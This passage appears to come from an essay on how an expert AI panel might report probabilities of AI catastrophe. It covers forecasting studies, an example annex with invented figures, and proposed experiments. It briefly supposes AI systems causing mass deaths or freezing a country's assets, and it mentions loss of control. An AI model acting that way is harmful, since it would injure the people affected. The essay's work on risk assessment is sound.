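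*Nearer steps* have the advantage that people can check them. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI risk, about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely some of these events were and how much each would shift their view on extinction. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

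The most informative question was whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and the response will be ineffective. Another asked whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. But the answer to even the most informative question would tell the forecasters only about 6% as much as knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction. A panel can use such questions to decide what to monitor, but shouldn't expect them to establish the overall probability of catastrophe.

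A *range for each group* is the most informative option for a government that wants to know how seriously to take the whole subject. It is also the one that newspapers will most readily reduce to a single figure. An annex lets a panel print the ranges without asking everyone to sign them. The main text should still mention the annex and its widest range, because the Reactor Safety Study got into trouble with a summary that sounded surer than the pages behind it. With invented figures, the annex might read:

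> The members have not agreed on the figures below. In November 2026 we asked all 40 members, "What is the probability that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some time before 2050, if governments pass no further laws?" Sixteen members who work on AI gave answers from 0.1% to 30%, with a median of 4%. Thirteen from other fields gave answers from 0.01% to 10%, with a median of 0.5%. Eleven declined because they think nobody can estimate this. AI has never caused deaths on this scale, so the estimates rest on laboratory tests, incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, and theory.

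An AI panel today would probably do best to cover nearer steps towards catastrophe and conditional probabilities in its main text, and to put each group's range of estimates in an annex. Publishing a single agreed probability of catastrophe would be a mistake, because the panel's members would have to bargain over the number, and it would look more solid than any of the judgements behind it.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

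Some of the disagreement about publishing is over facts that researchers could test. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If the participants who did well over the eight years hold similar views on extinction, their estimates will deserve more weight, but Narayanan and Kapoor's case will be stronger if accuracy still has no connection with those views.

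Organisers could test skill at forecasting rare events without waiting until 2030. They could ask the same few hundred people to forecast 800 unlikely events that will resolve within a year, then compare the results with those of simple rules. They could also ask half of a group of AI experts for percentages and the other half for odds. If the medians differ by a factor of two, the public's enormous swing came mostly from unfamiliarity with small numbers. If they differ by a factor of 100, no panel should publish either figure.

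The effect on readers is just as easy to study. A panel could give 200 officials the same chapter on loss of control, include the annex for half of them, and ask each to choose between a cheap measure, an expensive one and none. A week later it could ask what they remember. If the officials who saw the annex remember one number and forget the range, the panel should keep the bounds and drop the medians. If they choose more consistently than the other officials and can explain the disagreement between the groups that gave the estimates, the fear of misuse is a weak reason to leave the figures out.
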